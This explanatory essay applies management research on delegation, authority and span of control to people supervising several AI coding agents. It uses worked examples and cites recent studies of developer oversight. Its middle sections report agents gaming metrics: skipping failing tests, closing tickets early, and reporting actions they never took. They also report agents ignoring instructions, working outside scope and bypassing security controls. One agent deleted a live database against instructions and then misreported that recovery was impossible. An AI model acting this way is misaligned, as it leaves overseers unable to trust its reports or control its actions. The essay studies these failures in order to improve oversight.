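# What management and delegation research predicts about supervising fleets of AI agents

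## How people supervise AI agents and what management research offers

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps using tools. It opens files, runs commands, reads the results and chooses the next step, often without anyone approving each one. Software that only completes the line a programmer is typing does not count. A fleet is several agents working at the same time under one person, the overseer, who is responsible for their work. The overseer assigns tasks, decides how many agents to run at once, checks progress and tries to get good work from them. Managers do the same with people, and researchers have spent decades studying how they do it and what goes wrong. It is unclear how much of that research applies when the subordinates are AI systems.

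Software developers faced this question early. In *What I Learned Running 3 Claude Agents in Parallel for a Week*, Kustra (2026) describes building three open-source libraries for mobile apps in a week, each with its own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The work began with one agent and one written plan. While that agent wrote code, Kustra drafted the plan for the next library in another window, and soon all three projects had early working versions. Bugs then appeared, and the first attempt at one library, which moves users between the screens of an app, turned out to be inconsistent and faulty. For the second attempt, Kustra had the tests written first. These are small programs that check whether the library behaves as it should, and they all fail at the start because there is nothing yet to test. The agent then wrote code, ran the tests and revised until they passed, and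 it got nearly everything right in one go. By the end of the week, all three libraries were ready to publish.

Kustra also reports that all three agents sometimes finished and sat idle while Kustra was still typing instructions to one of them. Hasty prompts full of typos sent agents in the wrong direction, and the fix was to clear the conversation and paste in the original prompt again. Kustra turned off the dialogs in which agents request permission before acting, because each one interrupted other work. This saved attention but removed a safeguard. The account comes from a company blog post that ends by inviting customers to get in touch, so it is better evidence of how Kustra spent the week than of the libraries' quality.

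Kustra says little about questions that come up halfway through a task. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ParallelPilot*, in which an invented developer, Amelia, divides five small jobs among three agents (also the most common number among the 14 developers they interviewed). Two of the jobs change the same file, so Amelia reviews and confirms the first change before she starts the second. Another agent, which is adding retries to a data-import program, stops to ask whether the whole import should fail or the program should skip the record when the retries run out. Amelia answers and the agent carries on. In the interviews, the signals that developers missed most consistently were requests for clarification and errors, and some developers came back to a window to find an agent stuck.

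### Four forms of oversight work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives the most useful description of this work so far. The three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents daily. The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four forms of oversight.

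"A priori control" is the researchers' term for whatever a developer sets up before giving the agent a task. One participant kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another kept a file of standing instructions in the project folder and considered it the most important asset. Others kept the default settings, and several felt they had little control over how the agent worked, whatever they did.

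In "co-planning", the developer and agent draft a plan together and break the work into pieces small enough to test separately. Sometimes the developer writes the few crucial lines of code and leaves the rest to the agent. Developers put effort into planning to avoid repairs later, but they found it hard to know how much detail to give. One gave the example of a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent will hard-code that trip, but the program needs a setting for the length of the break.

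Live monitoring means watching an agent's actions or written reasoning as it works, and stopping it if it goes wrong. The participants rarely did this and instead relied on rough cues, such as a run taking unusually long. Those who tried to correct an agent mid-run found that this didn't work reliably. One participant stopped the agent, rewrote the prompt and started over, much as Kustra did.

Participants talked mostly about reviewing the work afterwards. Developers read through the changed code, ran tests or had a second model judge the output. How strictly they reviewed depended on the stakes: one participant approved every line of serious software, while another let agents work freely on throwaway prototypes. Reading someone else's code is slow, and each round of fixes may change parts that were fine before, so developers have to read it again. Many participants therefore checked the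 plan or the test results instead of the code.

Review in this loose sense falls short of an audit, which checks finished work, and the agent's report of it, against evidence. A developer who reads the agent's summary and finds it plausible has reviewed the work without auditing it. This matters because the same system that did the work also wrote the summary.

The four forms should be treated with some caution. The interview questions moved from before an agent's work to after it, and the researchers say the resulting structure is an organising device. They initially disagreed about whether control in advance and joint planning were separate. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' own company, because developers elsewhere had signed nondisclosure agreements. The tasks were also small and soon finished, which probably explains why so few participants watched an agent work.

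A second study, with a different method, gives partial support. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers work with agents on tasks of their own for about 40 minutes and then had them draw how they supervise. The drawings yielded seven stages. Planning, monitoring and review are all there, and so is "updating assets", in which a developer rewrites the standing instructions after a task, which amounts to control in advance for the next one. Two further stages are corrections, either by telling the agent what to change or by changing it oneself. The remaining stage, waiting, is the one that makes a fleet possible: the developer leaves an agent running and goes off, in some cases to instruct another. (The participants had seen an older scheme, made for supervising autopilots and industrial robots, before they drew anything, so the agreement is less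 independent than it looks.)

Park and colleagues also read developers' discussions on Reddit from the summer of 2026. In the 30 threads they coded first, 366 of 1,114 excerpts concerned review and only 73 concerned monitoring. Posts are a poor measure of how people spend their day, but the pattern fits the interviews. The pattern may not last, though. One of the Reddit developers described leaving agents to work for days, and a mistake on the first day of such a run does far more harm than a mistake in a ten-minute job.

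### The principal-agent problem

Economists explain the need for this supervision by the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone to do work as you intend when they know more about it than you do and may have other goals. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the classic definition, in which the principal is the person who engages another to perform a service and gives them some authority to make decisions, and the "agent" is the person engaged. The economists' agent is therefore a human being, often an employee. Below, "agent" always means the AI system, and "worker" means the person economists call an agent.

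In *Agency Theory*, a review of the field, Eisenhardt (1989) writes that the agency problem arises when the principal and the worker want different things and the principal finds it difficult or expensive to verify what the worker is doing. One form of the problem is moral hazard, in which the worker holds back effort. For example, a company scientist might pursue a private project on work time when the research is too complex for management to notice. The other is adverse selection, in which the worker misrepresents their ability, as when the scientist claims experience in a specialty that the employer cannot judge.

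Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give a small worked example of moral hazard. A mine owner cannot see whether a miner works hard. With hard work the mine yields $2,000 two times in three and $500 otherwise; with slack work the odds are reversed. On fixed pay, which the model sets at zero for simplicity, the miner gains nothing from effort and slacks. The owner can then expect

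(1/3 × $2,000) + (2/3 × $500) = $1,000.

Now suppose the owner pays a $100 bonus whenever the mine yields the larger sum. Hard work raises the miner's chance of the bonus from one third to two thirds, which is worth about $33. A miner who minds the effort less than that will work hard, and the owner can expect

(2/3 × $1,900) + (1/3 × $500) ≈ $1,433.

The bonus works only because two things are true together. The owner cannot see the effort, and the miner dislikes effort and wants money.

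The first of these clearly still holds for AI agents. Rauba and colleagues give three reasons. Each agent works from its own limited context window (the text it can consider at one time), so it may have processed material that its supervisor never saw. Nobody can work out an agent's reasons by inspecting its billions of internal parameters. And the reasoning an agent displays may be partial, or an explanation made up after the fact. In Amelia's case, the agent also lacked information that its supervisor had, since it could not know what she wanted done with a failed record.

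Whether agents have goals of their own is more contested. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models covertly pursued goals nobody had assigned, whereas Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework, hold that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. An overseer may not need to settle this question. Eisenhardt makes conflicting goals part of the definition, but *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that in economics they are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that unequal information can lead even a perfectly willing subordinate to do something the principal does not want. An agent that has misread its instructions and reports success needs checking as much as one with a secret aim, though the two may call for different remedies.

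### Which findings should carry over

Four areas of management research are relevant to supervising AI agents. Delegation research covers which tasks a manager should hand over and how much freedom to give the person who takes them on. Research on span of control, the number of subordinates one manager supervises directly, covers how large that number can grow before supervision suffers. Monitoring research compares watching workers with judging their output, and covers how often a manager should check. Motivation research covers what makes workers try harder, such as pay, goals, praise and threats.

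Practitioners already use these ideas informally. Kustra advises treating the agent as a talented colleague who has just joined the team, and reports that the more one does so, the better it performs. The reason is that a new colleague does not know the codebase yet. This supports explaining things to the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent cares about being welcomed. A developer who gave the same explanations in a cold tone might do equally well.

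The same question can be put to any management finding: why does it hold? There are three broad possibilities.

- It may rest on the manager's limits, that is, on how much one person can attend to, remember and read in a day.
- It may rest on who knows what, because the worker has seen things that the manager has not.
- It may rest on the worker's psychology, such as fear of dismissal, pride in the work, tiredness or a sense of fairness.

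A management finding may depend on the manager's limits, the worker's traits, or both, which can be tested by removing each in turn and checking whether the finding still holds. Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, reports being able to review and accept only one significant change at a time, however many agents are running. This constraint would disappear if Willison had unlimited attention but remain if human programmers replaced the agents, so it depends on the manager's limits. The miner's bonus depends on both, because it is pointless if the owner can watch the miner or if the miner has no use for money. A finding of this kind applies to AI agents only if both conditions hold for them.

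The working hypothesis is that findings about the manager's limits transfer best to AI agents, because the manager is still human, and findings about the worker's psychology transfer worst. Findings about information gaps between manager and worker should fall in between. Those gaps remain with agents, but they differ because software can log every command an agent runs, and an overseer can restore an earlier state and rerun the task, which no employer can do with an employee.

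Several researchers have reached parts of this ranking in other ways. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, says groups of agents partly resemble human organisations. Both have to divide work and hand it over, but groups of agents are held together by prompts, memory and permissions instead of motivation, trust and employment. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, also expect some management findings not to apply to agents, partly because agents lack human incentives.

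It remains a hypothesis, and there is already some evidence against a crude version of it. Lattimer and colleagues report that agents show groupthink, the tendency of a group to settle on a shared view too early, and superstitious learning, in which a group draws a lesson from a coincidence. Both sound like human psychology, but perhaps only the symptoms carry over. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes and to agree with what they are told, so they could converge without the social pressure that people feel. A manager's remedy for groupthink might then fail even though the diagnosis was right. But language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it would not be very surprising if words that influence people also changed what agents do.

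The middle of the ranking can also be challenged. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that monitoring, incentives or enforcement will work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. If Kolt is right about monitoring, a complete log does little for an overseer who cannot read it in time or understand it. Even the manager's limits are not entirely fixed, because software can do some of the remembering and checking. The hypothesis would be wrong about the top of the ranking if such tools freed overseers from the limits that managers of people face, and wrong about the bottom if threats and praise worked on agents for the same reasons they work on employees.

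## Deciding what to delegate and how much discretion to give

Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed checked an agent's plan or test results instead of its code. They could still reject the code, but without reading it they had little reason to, so in effect the agent decided what went into the codebase. Aghion and Tirole (1997) give an economic model of this situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which tends to go to whoever has the information. A manager who knows little about the options will usually "rubber-stamp" a better-informed worker's proposal, since overruling it risks choosing something worse.

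In the model, a manager and a worker each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. Neither would choose blindly, because at least one project is very bad. Let E be the manager's chance of finding out what the projects are worth, and e the worker's chance. The manager's favourite project is worth B to her. The worker's favourite may be a different one, worth only a fraction α of that to her on average. If she keeps formal authority, she picks her own favourite when she is informed and otherwise accepts the worker's proposal. Leaving aside the cost of her time, she can expect

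E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB.

If she gives the worker formal authority and cannot take it back, an informed worker picks. Her own knowledge matters only when the worker has none, so she can expect

e × αB + (1 − e) × E × B.

Invented numbers show how the model's formulas work. Suppose the manager's preferred project is worth 100 to her (B), and there is a 0.9 chance that the worker's preferred project is equally good for her (α). If she keeps authority, she has a 0.5 chance of learning which project is best (E) and the worker has a 0.4 chance (e), so she expects 50 + 18 = 68. If she delegates, the worker has more reason to study the projects, because she can't overrule the choice, and she has less. If e then rises to 0.8 and E falls to 0.2, she expects 72 + 4 = 76, so she should hand over the decision. But if α is only 0.6, she expects 62 from keeping authority and 52 from giving it up. Delegating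 increases the worker's initiative but reduces her control, and losing control hurts her more when the two want different things.

Handing over authority helps only if it makes the worker try harder. If e stays at 0.4 and E at 0.5, with α back at 0.9, handing over authority yields 66 instead of 68. In general, when effort is fixed, the loss is E × e × (1 − α) × B, which is never negative. An AI agent probably does not research a problem more thoroughly because its overseer has promised not to interfere. If it doesn't, the best-known argument for empowering employees gives an overseer no reason to give up the right to overrule an agent.

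The half of the model about information still applies. Aghion and Tirole show that a manager with too many subordinates, or too little time before a decision, investigates less and approves more. Someone with five agents waiting has both problems. The overseer keeps formal authority over everything but loses real authority over whatever they have no time to check, so it is better to choose deliberately what goes unchecked.

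Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise called contingent delegation. The worker may start without approval, and the manager can stop or reverse the work later, but she will do so only if the work would do more harm than stopping or reversing it. Version control keeps every earlier state of the files, so code changes are easy to reverse and the overseer gives up very little by letting an agent start without approval, but an email to a customer can't be reversed once the agent has sent it.

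Political scientists have studied the role of shared aims under the name "ally principle". As Palus and Yackee (2017), in *Partisan Alignment and Delegation to the U.S. Bureaucracy*, explain it, politicians who agree with an agency are less uncertain about what it will do, and so should allow it more discretion. Feinstein and Nou, in *Strategic Subdelegation*, found this pattern in data on US political appointees, who were more willing to hand power to civil servants with similar views. They did so most in the last months before the other party took over, which suggests that they also wanted to entrench their policies. (Some theoretical models yield exceptions, in which a manager does better with a subordinate who is slightly biased.)

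An appointee can learn a good deal about a civil servant's aims from their record and reputation, but an overseer has less evidence about an agent's. The same agent may do what the overseer wanted when it fixes a failing test but misread the overseer's intention when it redesigns a screen, so its record on similar tasks is a better guide than a general impression.

### When delegating is worth the trouble

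Suppose a job would take an overseer 60 minutes, and for simplicity the overseer never gets it wrong. Giving instructions to an agent takes 5 minutes, and the agent fails one time in five. If the overseer catches the failure, they do the job themselves. If they miss it, they pay for the damage later. The agent's own running time does not count, because the overseer can do something else meanwhile. The expected cost of delegating is

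instructions + checking + chance of failure × (share caught × 60 minutes + share missed × damage).

The following invented figures show how much depends on checking and undoing.

| Task | Time to check | Failures caught | Damage if missed | Expected cost of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check and undo | 10 minutes | 95% | 8 hours | 31 minutes |
| Hard to check | 30 minutes | 50% | 8 hours | 89 minutes |
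| Easy to check, hard to undo | 10 minutes | 95% | 100 hours | 86 minutes |

Delegation halves the time needed for the first task but makes the other two take longer than doing them by hand, even though the agent is equally good at all three. Delegation breaks even at a success rate of about 44% on the first task and about 91% on the second. Delegating the second task without checking the agent's work would still take longer than doing it by hand, with an expected time of 101 minutes.

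The third row assumes that the overseer checks before the change takes effect. If the agent has already deleted the records, a later check cannot restore them, and the expected time lost rises to 1,215 minutes, or about 20 hours. An audit therefore cannot replace prior approval for actions that nobody can undo.

Tomašev and colleagues build their framework for AI delegation partly on these two properties, which they call verifiability and reversibility. If work can be checked easily and reliably, as when software verifies a mathematical proof, an overseer can delegate it without trusting whoever does it. Open-ended research can't be checked this way, so it needs either a trusted subordinate or labor-intensive oversight. They would give an agent standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse, but for high-stakes work they would grant access only for the length of the task, with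 human approval where appropriate.

Tomašev and colleagues' most practical proposal is "contract-first decomposition". The overseer delegates a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result, and otherwise keeps dividing it until each piece fits an available check. This moves work from the second row of the table to the first. Division has a limit, because every piece needs its own instructions and check. Those take 15 minutes with the figures above, so a ten-minute job is not worth delegating. Tomašev and colleagues likewise suggest that short, predictable and unimportant tasks should bypass the formal process. They have not tested the framework. There is also a risk, not shown in the table, that every piece may pass its check and the whole still be wrong.

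### When the task is done but the terms are broken

The calculations above assume that a task either succeeds or fails. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied cases that fit neither category, in which an agent carries out the task in a way the user did not want. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for reports of such conduct, excluding plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. They found 6,623 reports in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 types.

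The most common type, at 15.4% of reports, was an agent that kept running without making progress. In 13.0% of reports the agent ignored an explicit instruction, in 11.5% it departed from the agreed plan, and in 10.3% it reported actions it had not taken. One user wanted advice on a document, but the agent started rewriting it. Another asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked the tests to be skipped. A company measured an agent on how fast it resolved support tickets, and the agent closed them before customers had confirmed a fix. The last two cases are metric gaming, and someone who looked only at the score would have counted both as successes.

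These percentages are shares of complaints, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent misbehaves. The posts came mainly from programmers' forums, and people post about what annoys or surprises them. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026, showing each of them descriptions of five failure types. The share of users who had encountered a type was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. When the researchers asked for an example without prompting, only about half the participants described a specific failure, and the answers covered 14 of the 23 types. An overseer who decides what to delegate by recalling past trouble is therefore probably working from a poor sample.

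Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate the more serious failures as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Bypassing a security control got the highest severity score, 4.24 out of 5, and was among the types they expected to be hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and many were imagining a failure they had never encountered. Those who had encountered one tended to rate it as less serious and easier to notice. Experience may have made them better judges, or they may have encountered only failures that are easy to notice.

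If the pattern is real, the earlier table is too favourable to delegation because it uses averages. Suppose half of the failures in the first row would each cause one hour of damage if missed and the other half 15 hours, which still averages eight. If the overseer catches all the small failures and 90% of the large ones, the catch rate is still 95%, but the expected damage from missed failures rises from 24 to 45 minutes per failure because all the missed ones are large.

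*Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes Delegated Agency Theory, which defines "delegation fidelity" as the match a user perceives between the terms they believe they set and the behaviour they later experience. In the theory, fidelity depends on how well the user specified the terms, whether the agent's abilities suit the setting, how visible its conduct is, and how easily the user can recover from mistakes. These are sensible things to ask about before handing over a task. But fidelity depends on what the user perceives, so a high score could mean good conduct or poor visibility. A user who never finds out that an agent switched off a security check will report high fidelity.

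### An agent that rarely objects

In human organisations, both managers and workers catch mistakes. Workers often notice that an instruction makes no sense, because they know things the manager does not, and many say so before doing any harm.

Tomašev and colleagues use two ideas from research on people to explain how delegation can fail. The first is the authority gradient, an aviation term for a large gap in capability, experience or authority that hinders communication. A senior person may overestimate what a junior person knows and give vague orders, and the junior person may notice a danger but not mention it. The second is the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that training and standing instructions set the limits of this zone for current AI systems, which comply with any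 instruction that does not clearly violate those limits.

An employee's zone of indifference, the range of instructions they accept without question, is narrower than an agent's in useful ways. A bookkeeper may pay a hundred invoices without comment but stop at one from a supplier that closed last year, even if no rule mentions closed suppliers. An agent with the same facts in its files may pay that invoice too, because it was told to pay the invoices.

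Agents do ask questions, as Amelia's did when her instructions didn't say what to do with a failed record. But some evidence suggests that they too rarely challenge instructions that are clear but mistaken. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, 17 people rated "agreement bias", in which an agent defers to the user despite contrary evidence, and 15 of them had experienced it. On Reddit, 276 reports concerned agents that took consequential steps without asking, compared with 81 about agents that asked when they should have carried on.

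An agent that complies with nearly everything lets through errors that a worker would have stopped, and it also leaves the overseer with less evidence about whether an instruction is sound. When a colleague who speaks up readily accepts an instruction without comment, that is mild evidence that the instruction is sound. The agent's silence is not evidence of this, but an overseer used to managing people may still read it as agreement.

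The usual remedies for silence in people may not work on AI agents either. Aghion and Tirole's worker withholds information for fear that a well-informed manager will overrule them, and a junior pilot may fear the captain. Reassurance addresses both fears. An agent that has learned to comply needs something else, such as an instruction to list reasons against the plan before starting. Tomašev and colleagues want developers to build in the ability to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question, which they call "dynamic cognitive friction". Too much questioning would also cause problems. Participants rated needless questions as a minor failure, at 1.93 out of 5 for severity, but Kustra found permission requests disruptive enough to switch them off.

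The framework also recommends steeper authority gradients, meaning tighter control from above, for irreversible tasks. Yet it describes steep gradients as a reason subordinates keep quiet, and objections are most valuable when a task is irreversible. An overseer can restrict what an agent may do and still ask it to object, but the request to object has to be a separate instruction.

### Tight instructions or a free hand

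Some writers conclude that agents need close direction. In *The Revenge of Command-and-Control*, Appelo complains that agents do nothing without explicit orders and worries that managers who get used to this will start treating people the same way. Agents are no longer so passive. Mittal and colleagues counted 498 reports of agents doing work outside their assigned task, but this overreach is as good a reason for tight instructions as passivity is.

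*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger argument. A manager who delegates to a person can leave much of what matters unsaid, because the worker has picked up the organisation's priorities through training and daily contact. The manager can also ask whether the worker sees why something matters and correct them if they don't. An agent has not learned those priorities this way, and talking to it does not guarantee a lasting change in how it behaves. The overseer therefore has to write the shared understanding down in advance.

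Their example is a research leader whose agent handles her correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full calendar. Over a week, the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice. She cares about supervising students and would never have approved the pattern, but no single refusal reveals it. Relying on contract-first decomposition has the same problem, since a check on each refusal would pass.

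Baum and colleagues recommend that a supervisor write down four things: what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it when no rule applies, and when it must hand a matter back to her. They do not think she could write a complete set of rules. For example, she might let the agent turn down unsolicited requests from journalists, but then a long-standing collaborator might write to her as a journalist. The same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another, so she has to inspect what the agent did and revise the document. Holmström (2026) similarly argues that organisations should periodically renegotiate the authority they delegate as models and working practices change.

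This is a philosophical argument, and the contrast with people is somewhat overdrawn. A file of standing instructions that grows after each task gives an agent some of what a person learns in an apprenticeship. But writing a rule down does not ensure that an agent will follow it. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes the Replit coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes, and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. A permission setting that denied the agent access would have protected the database better than another instruction in the prompt. Agents may be getting better at following instructions. Failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of the reports that Mittal and colleagues collected over 18 months, although the share would also fall if users reported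 more problems of other kinds.

The main reason to give an agent discretion is that the overseer has limited time and knowledge. Specifying every step is often most of the work of doing the job, and the agent may discover things about the files that make the specified steps wrong. Aghion and Tirole reach a related conclusion about firms, that managers should keep the decisions they already understand well and are more likely to delegate where they lack experience.

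The earlier figures give a rough idea of when detailed instructions are worth writing. Suppose an overseer spends another 30 minutes on them. Even if they prevented every failure, they would save only 16 minutes on the task that is easy to check and undo, compared with 54 on the one that is hard to check and 71 on the one that is hard to undo. Detailed instructions are also more worthwhile if the overseer can reuse them. So it makes sense to be strict about boundaries, irreversible steps, and when the agent must stop and ask. Within those limits, an agent can have fairly wide discretion over work that the overseer can test and discard.

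Users seem to arrive at something similar after a bad experience. One of Mittal and colleagues' participants discarded all of an agent's changes and redid the fix by hand. That participant now spells out the scope of each task and reads the changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. Changing the instructions was the most common remedy, at 36%. Participants turned to permissions when an agent had exceeded its authority and to manual checks when its reports had been misleading.

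### Taking control back

Yan and colleagues ask when an overseer should change their mind about delegating partway through a task, given that human work is expensive and every handover has a cost.

Their answer rests on the idea that errors cluster. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location and later claimed that a piece of set-up was missing when it was there. An error of this kind can stay in the text that the agent is working from and mislead it again. Yan and colleagues represent this with a Hawkes process, a mathematical model first used for other kinds of events that trigger more of their kind. The expected rate of errors at any moment is

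baseline rate + a contribution from each past error, which fades with time.

Suppose the baseline rate is one error an hour, and each error raises the expected rate by two an hour, an increase that halves every ten minutes. Right after two errors in quick succession, the expected rate is five an hour. After half an hour with no more errors, it has fallen to 1.5. An overseer would have good reason to step in after the two errors and to hand the work back after the error-free half-hour.

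Yan and colleagues tested whether past errors help predict new ones. They fitted models with and without past errors to records of agents at work, then compared their predictions on held-out records. The models that included past errors predicted better, both in 78 coding sessions containing 52 errors and in a second set of 950 benchmark runs. The analyses were exploratory, and the labels for the coding errors were provisional.

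They then simulated a project and trained a program to decide when the human should take over, how hard to check, and when to let the agent resume. The program scored better than leaving either the agent or the human in charge throughout. In runs that began with the agent in charge, the human had control 46% of the time at the baseline setting. This fell to 1% when the tendency of errors to trigger other errors was halved, and rose to 74% when it was increased by half. The cost of human work mattered as much. Raising its fixed part from 25% below the baseline to 25% above cut the human's share from 76% to 14%. When each handover cost more, whoever began in charge tended to stay in charge.

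These numbers come from a simulation and don't show how much of a real project a person should do. The model also assumes that the supervisor sees each error promptly and that checking makes later errors less likely. The first assumption is doubtful if the most serious failures are the hardest to notice, as Mittal and colleagues' participants believed. The supervisor may then notice a cluster of errors only long after it occurred. The method also can't serve as an emergency stop, because the program sets only the probability of a handover at any moment, and the exact time is random.

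Errors might also cluster because some sessions are harder than others, even if no error causes the next. The models took account of the code repository and the age of the session, but these probably don't capture every difference in difficulty. Recent errors are a warning in either case, but the best response depends on the cause. If old mistakes are misleading the agent, the overseer can clear the conversation and start again, as Kustra did. This is less work than taking over, but the model doesn't include it as an option. If the task is too hard for the agent, a fresh start will fail in the same way, and the human should do the work.

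## How many agents one person can supervise

When an overseer takes a task back from one agent, the others get less attention. How many subordinates a manager should have is one of the oldest questions in management. The research on it is mostly about the manager's limits, so it should apply fairly well to supervising AI agents.

*Relationship in Organization* (Graicunas, 1937, first published in 1933) makes the classic argument for supervising only a few people. Graicunas thought managers overlooked most of their burden because they measured it by the number of people they supervised. Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. He can speak to each of them alone, which makes two relationships. He can also speak to Dick while Harry is present, or to Harry while Dick is, and Graicunas counts these as two more because people behave differently in company. When Dick and Harry work together without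 him, Tom also has to bear in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick, which brings the total to six.

With n subordinates, each can meet the manager alone or with any combination of the other n − 1. There are 2^(n−1) such possibilities, so the manager has n × 2^(n−1) relationships of this kind. The subordinates also hold n × (n − 1) opinions of each other, so the total is

n × (2^(n−1) + n − 1).

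Four subordinates give 4 × (8 + 3) = 44 relationships, five give 5 × (16 + 4) = 100, and six give 6 × (32 + 5) = 222. Graicunas concluded that a manager should have at most five subordinates, and most probably only four.

The arithmetic is correct, but the limit doesn't follow from it. Graicunas assumes that a supervisor can watch at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 with groups, which are exactly the numbers for four subordinates. The paper also gives a second count, which includes each pair and each group only once. This lowers the totals for four, five and six subordinates to 21, 41 and 78, so six subordinates on the second count produce fewer relationships than five on the first. The bigger problem is that both counts include every possible relationship, and a possible relationship takes no time unless something happens in it. A manager with five subordinates could meet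 26 different groups of them, but most of those meetings will never take place.

Graicunas allowed an exception for routine work whose subordinates have little to do with each other. A British general in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them commanded similar infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. This exception is more useful for AI agents than the rule. When two agents work on unrelated projects, the overseer has no relationship between them to manage until they edit the same file. Of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed, 11 divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. One developer who had let agents' work overlap found that reconciling their changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another.

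### What the right span depends on

Management scholars mostly gave up looking for a single number of subordinates that one manager can supervise. Meier and Bohte (2003) write in *Span of Control and Public Organizations* that Herbert Simon attacked the field's rules in 1946 as ambiguous and contradictory, and that few people studied the subject afterward. Joan Woodward, one of the few who did, found that the median chief executive in the British industrial firms she examined had six direct subordinates, while first-line supervisors in mass production had 50 on average and as many as 90. A 2021 review by the Center for Evidence-Based Management also found no "magic number", according to the Zimbabwe Independent's *What is the optimum number of subordinates for a manager*.

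Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. In *Defining the Span of Control*, Ouchi and Dowling (1974) complained that researchers used the term in so many ways that it had nearly stopped being useful. Different definitions gave very different average spans, and even different correlations with other features of an organisation. They still thought the concept was worth keeping as a measure of how closely a superior and subordinates are in contact. Claims about agents are ambiguous in the same way. Someone who says they run eight agents may have eight windows open, eight agents working at once, or eight that they use over the course of a day. A measure of close contact would count only the agents whose work they read, which may be two of the eight.

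Average team size can also mislead, because a few very large teams pull it up. Harter's *Span of Control* reports that in Gallup surveys the average US manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier, while the median stayed at five or six.

In their own study of 678 Texas school districts from 1994 to 1997, Meier and Bohte tested Luther Gulick's suggestion that spans depend on how varied the work is, how stable the organisation is and how spread out its buildings are. A school administrator supervised 13.8 teachers on average. Administrators had fewer teachers where the staff held a wider mix of jobs and where more teachers left each year, and more where teachers were experienced. But spans were larger where there was a wider mix of teaching programmes. Meier and Bohte attribute this to specialist teachers, who dealt with the variety themselves and needed less supervision.

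An AI agent that starts each session with no memory of the last one resembles a new teacher, and a fleet of such agents resembles a school with very high turnover, unless standing instructions make up for the missing experience. It is probably harder for one person to supervise a mix of agents that write code, answer customers and prepare accounts than the same number of agents that all fix similar bugs.

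Districts with wider spans also had slightly better test scores, after Meier and Bohte controlled for income, race, class size and several other factors. Five more teachers per administrator was associated with scores about half a point higher, in a model whose predictions were typically off by nearly seven points. The cause may run the other way, since a well-run school may need fewer administrators. Still, Graicunas's argument would lead us to expect lower scores in districts with wider spans.

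*Structure and the Performance of Public Organizations* (2001) argued that span of control, the number of people one manager supervises, should matter less when a task is very easy or very hard. In its Texas data, span mattered most for tasks of moderate difficulty. This seems plausible for agents too. An agent will probably manage a trivial fix however many others are running, and no amount of attention will get it through a job far beyond its ability. The overseer's attention is worth most on jobs the agent can do with some correction.

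The right span also depends on the manager's goal. Theobald and Nicholson-Crotty's *The Many Faces of Span of Control* examined nearly 600 public bureaucracies and found some evidence that a structure that improves performance on one goal can hinder another. An overseer who wants the most finished jobs should therefore probably run a different number of agents than one who wants the fewest faults. Keren and Levhari's *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* uses a mathematical model to weigh wages against the cost of slow decisions. In the model, spans should be wider at the bottom of a hierarchy than at the top. The difference shrinks as speed becomes more important than wages, which matches the fairly uniform spans found in armies.

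None of this research directly measures how the right span depends on the harm an error would do. Presumably a manager should have fewer subordinates when errors are more harmful, because checking each subordinate's work takes longer. Research on robots can be used to work out how many fewer.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers faced the question when they wanted one operator to direct several machines. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, define fan-out as the number of robots a person can control at once, and estimate it as

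activity time ÷ interaction time.

Activity time is how long a robot works effectively after a command, until it stops making progress or gets another command. Interaction time is how long the person needs to attend to it. A driver interacts with a car nearly all the time it is active, so the two times are almost equal and nobody can drive two cars at once. A factory robot may run for months after a day of setup, so one person can supervise many.

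The same formula applies to agents. Suppose an agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention while the overseer reviews the result and writes the next instruction. The fan-out is 30 ÷ 5 = 6. An earlier formula, from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, divides the whole 35-minute cycle by 5 and gives 7. The two answers are compatible if an agent is idle while it gets attention. The overseer then rotates through seven agents, and six are working at any moment while the seventh gets attention.

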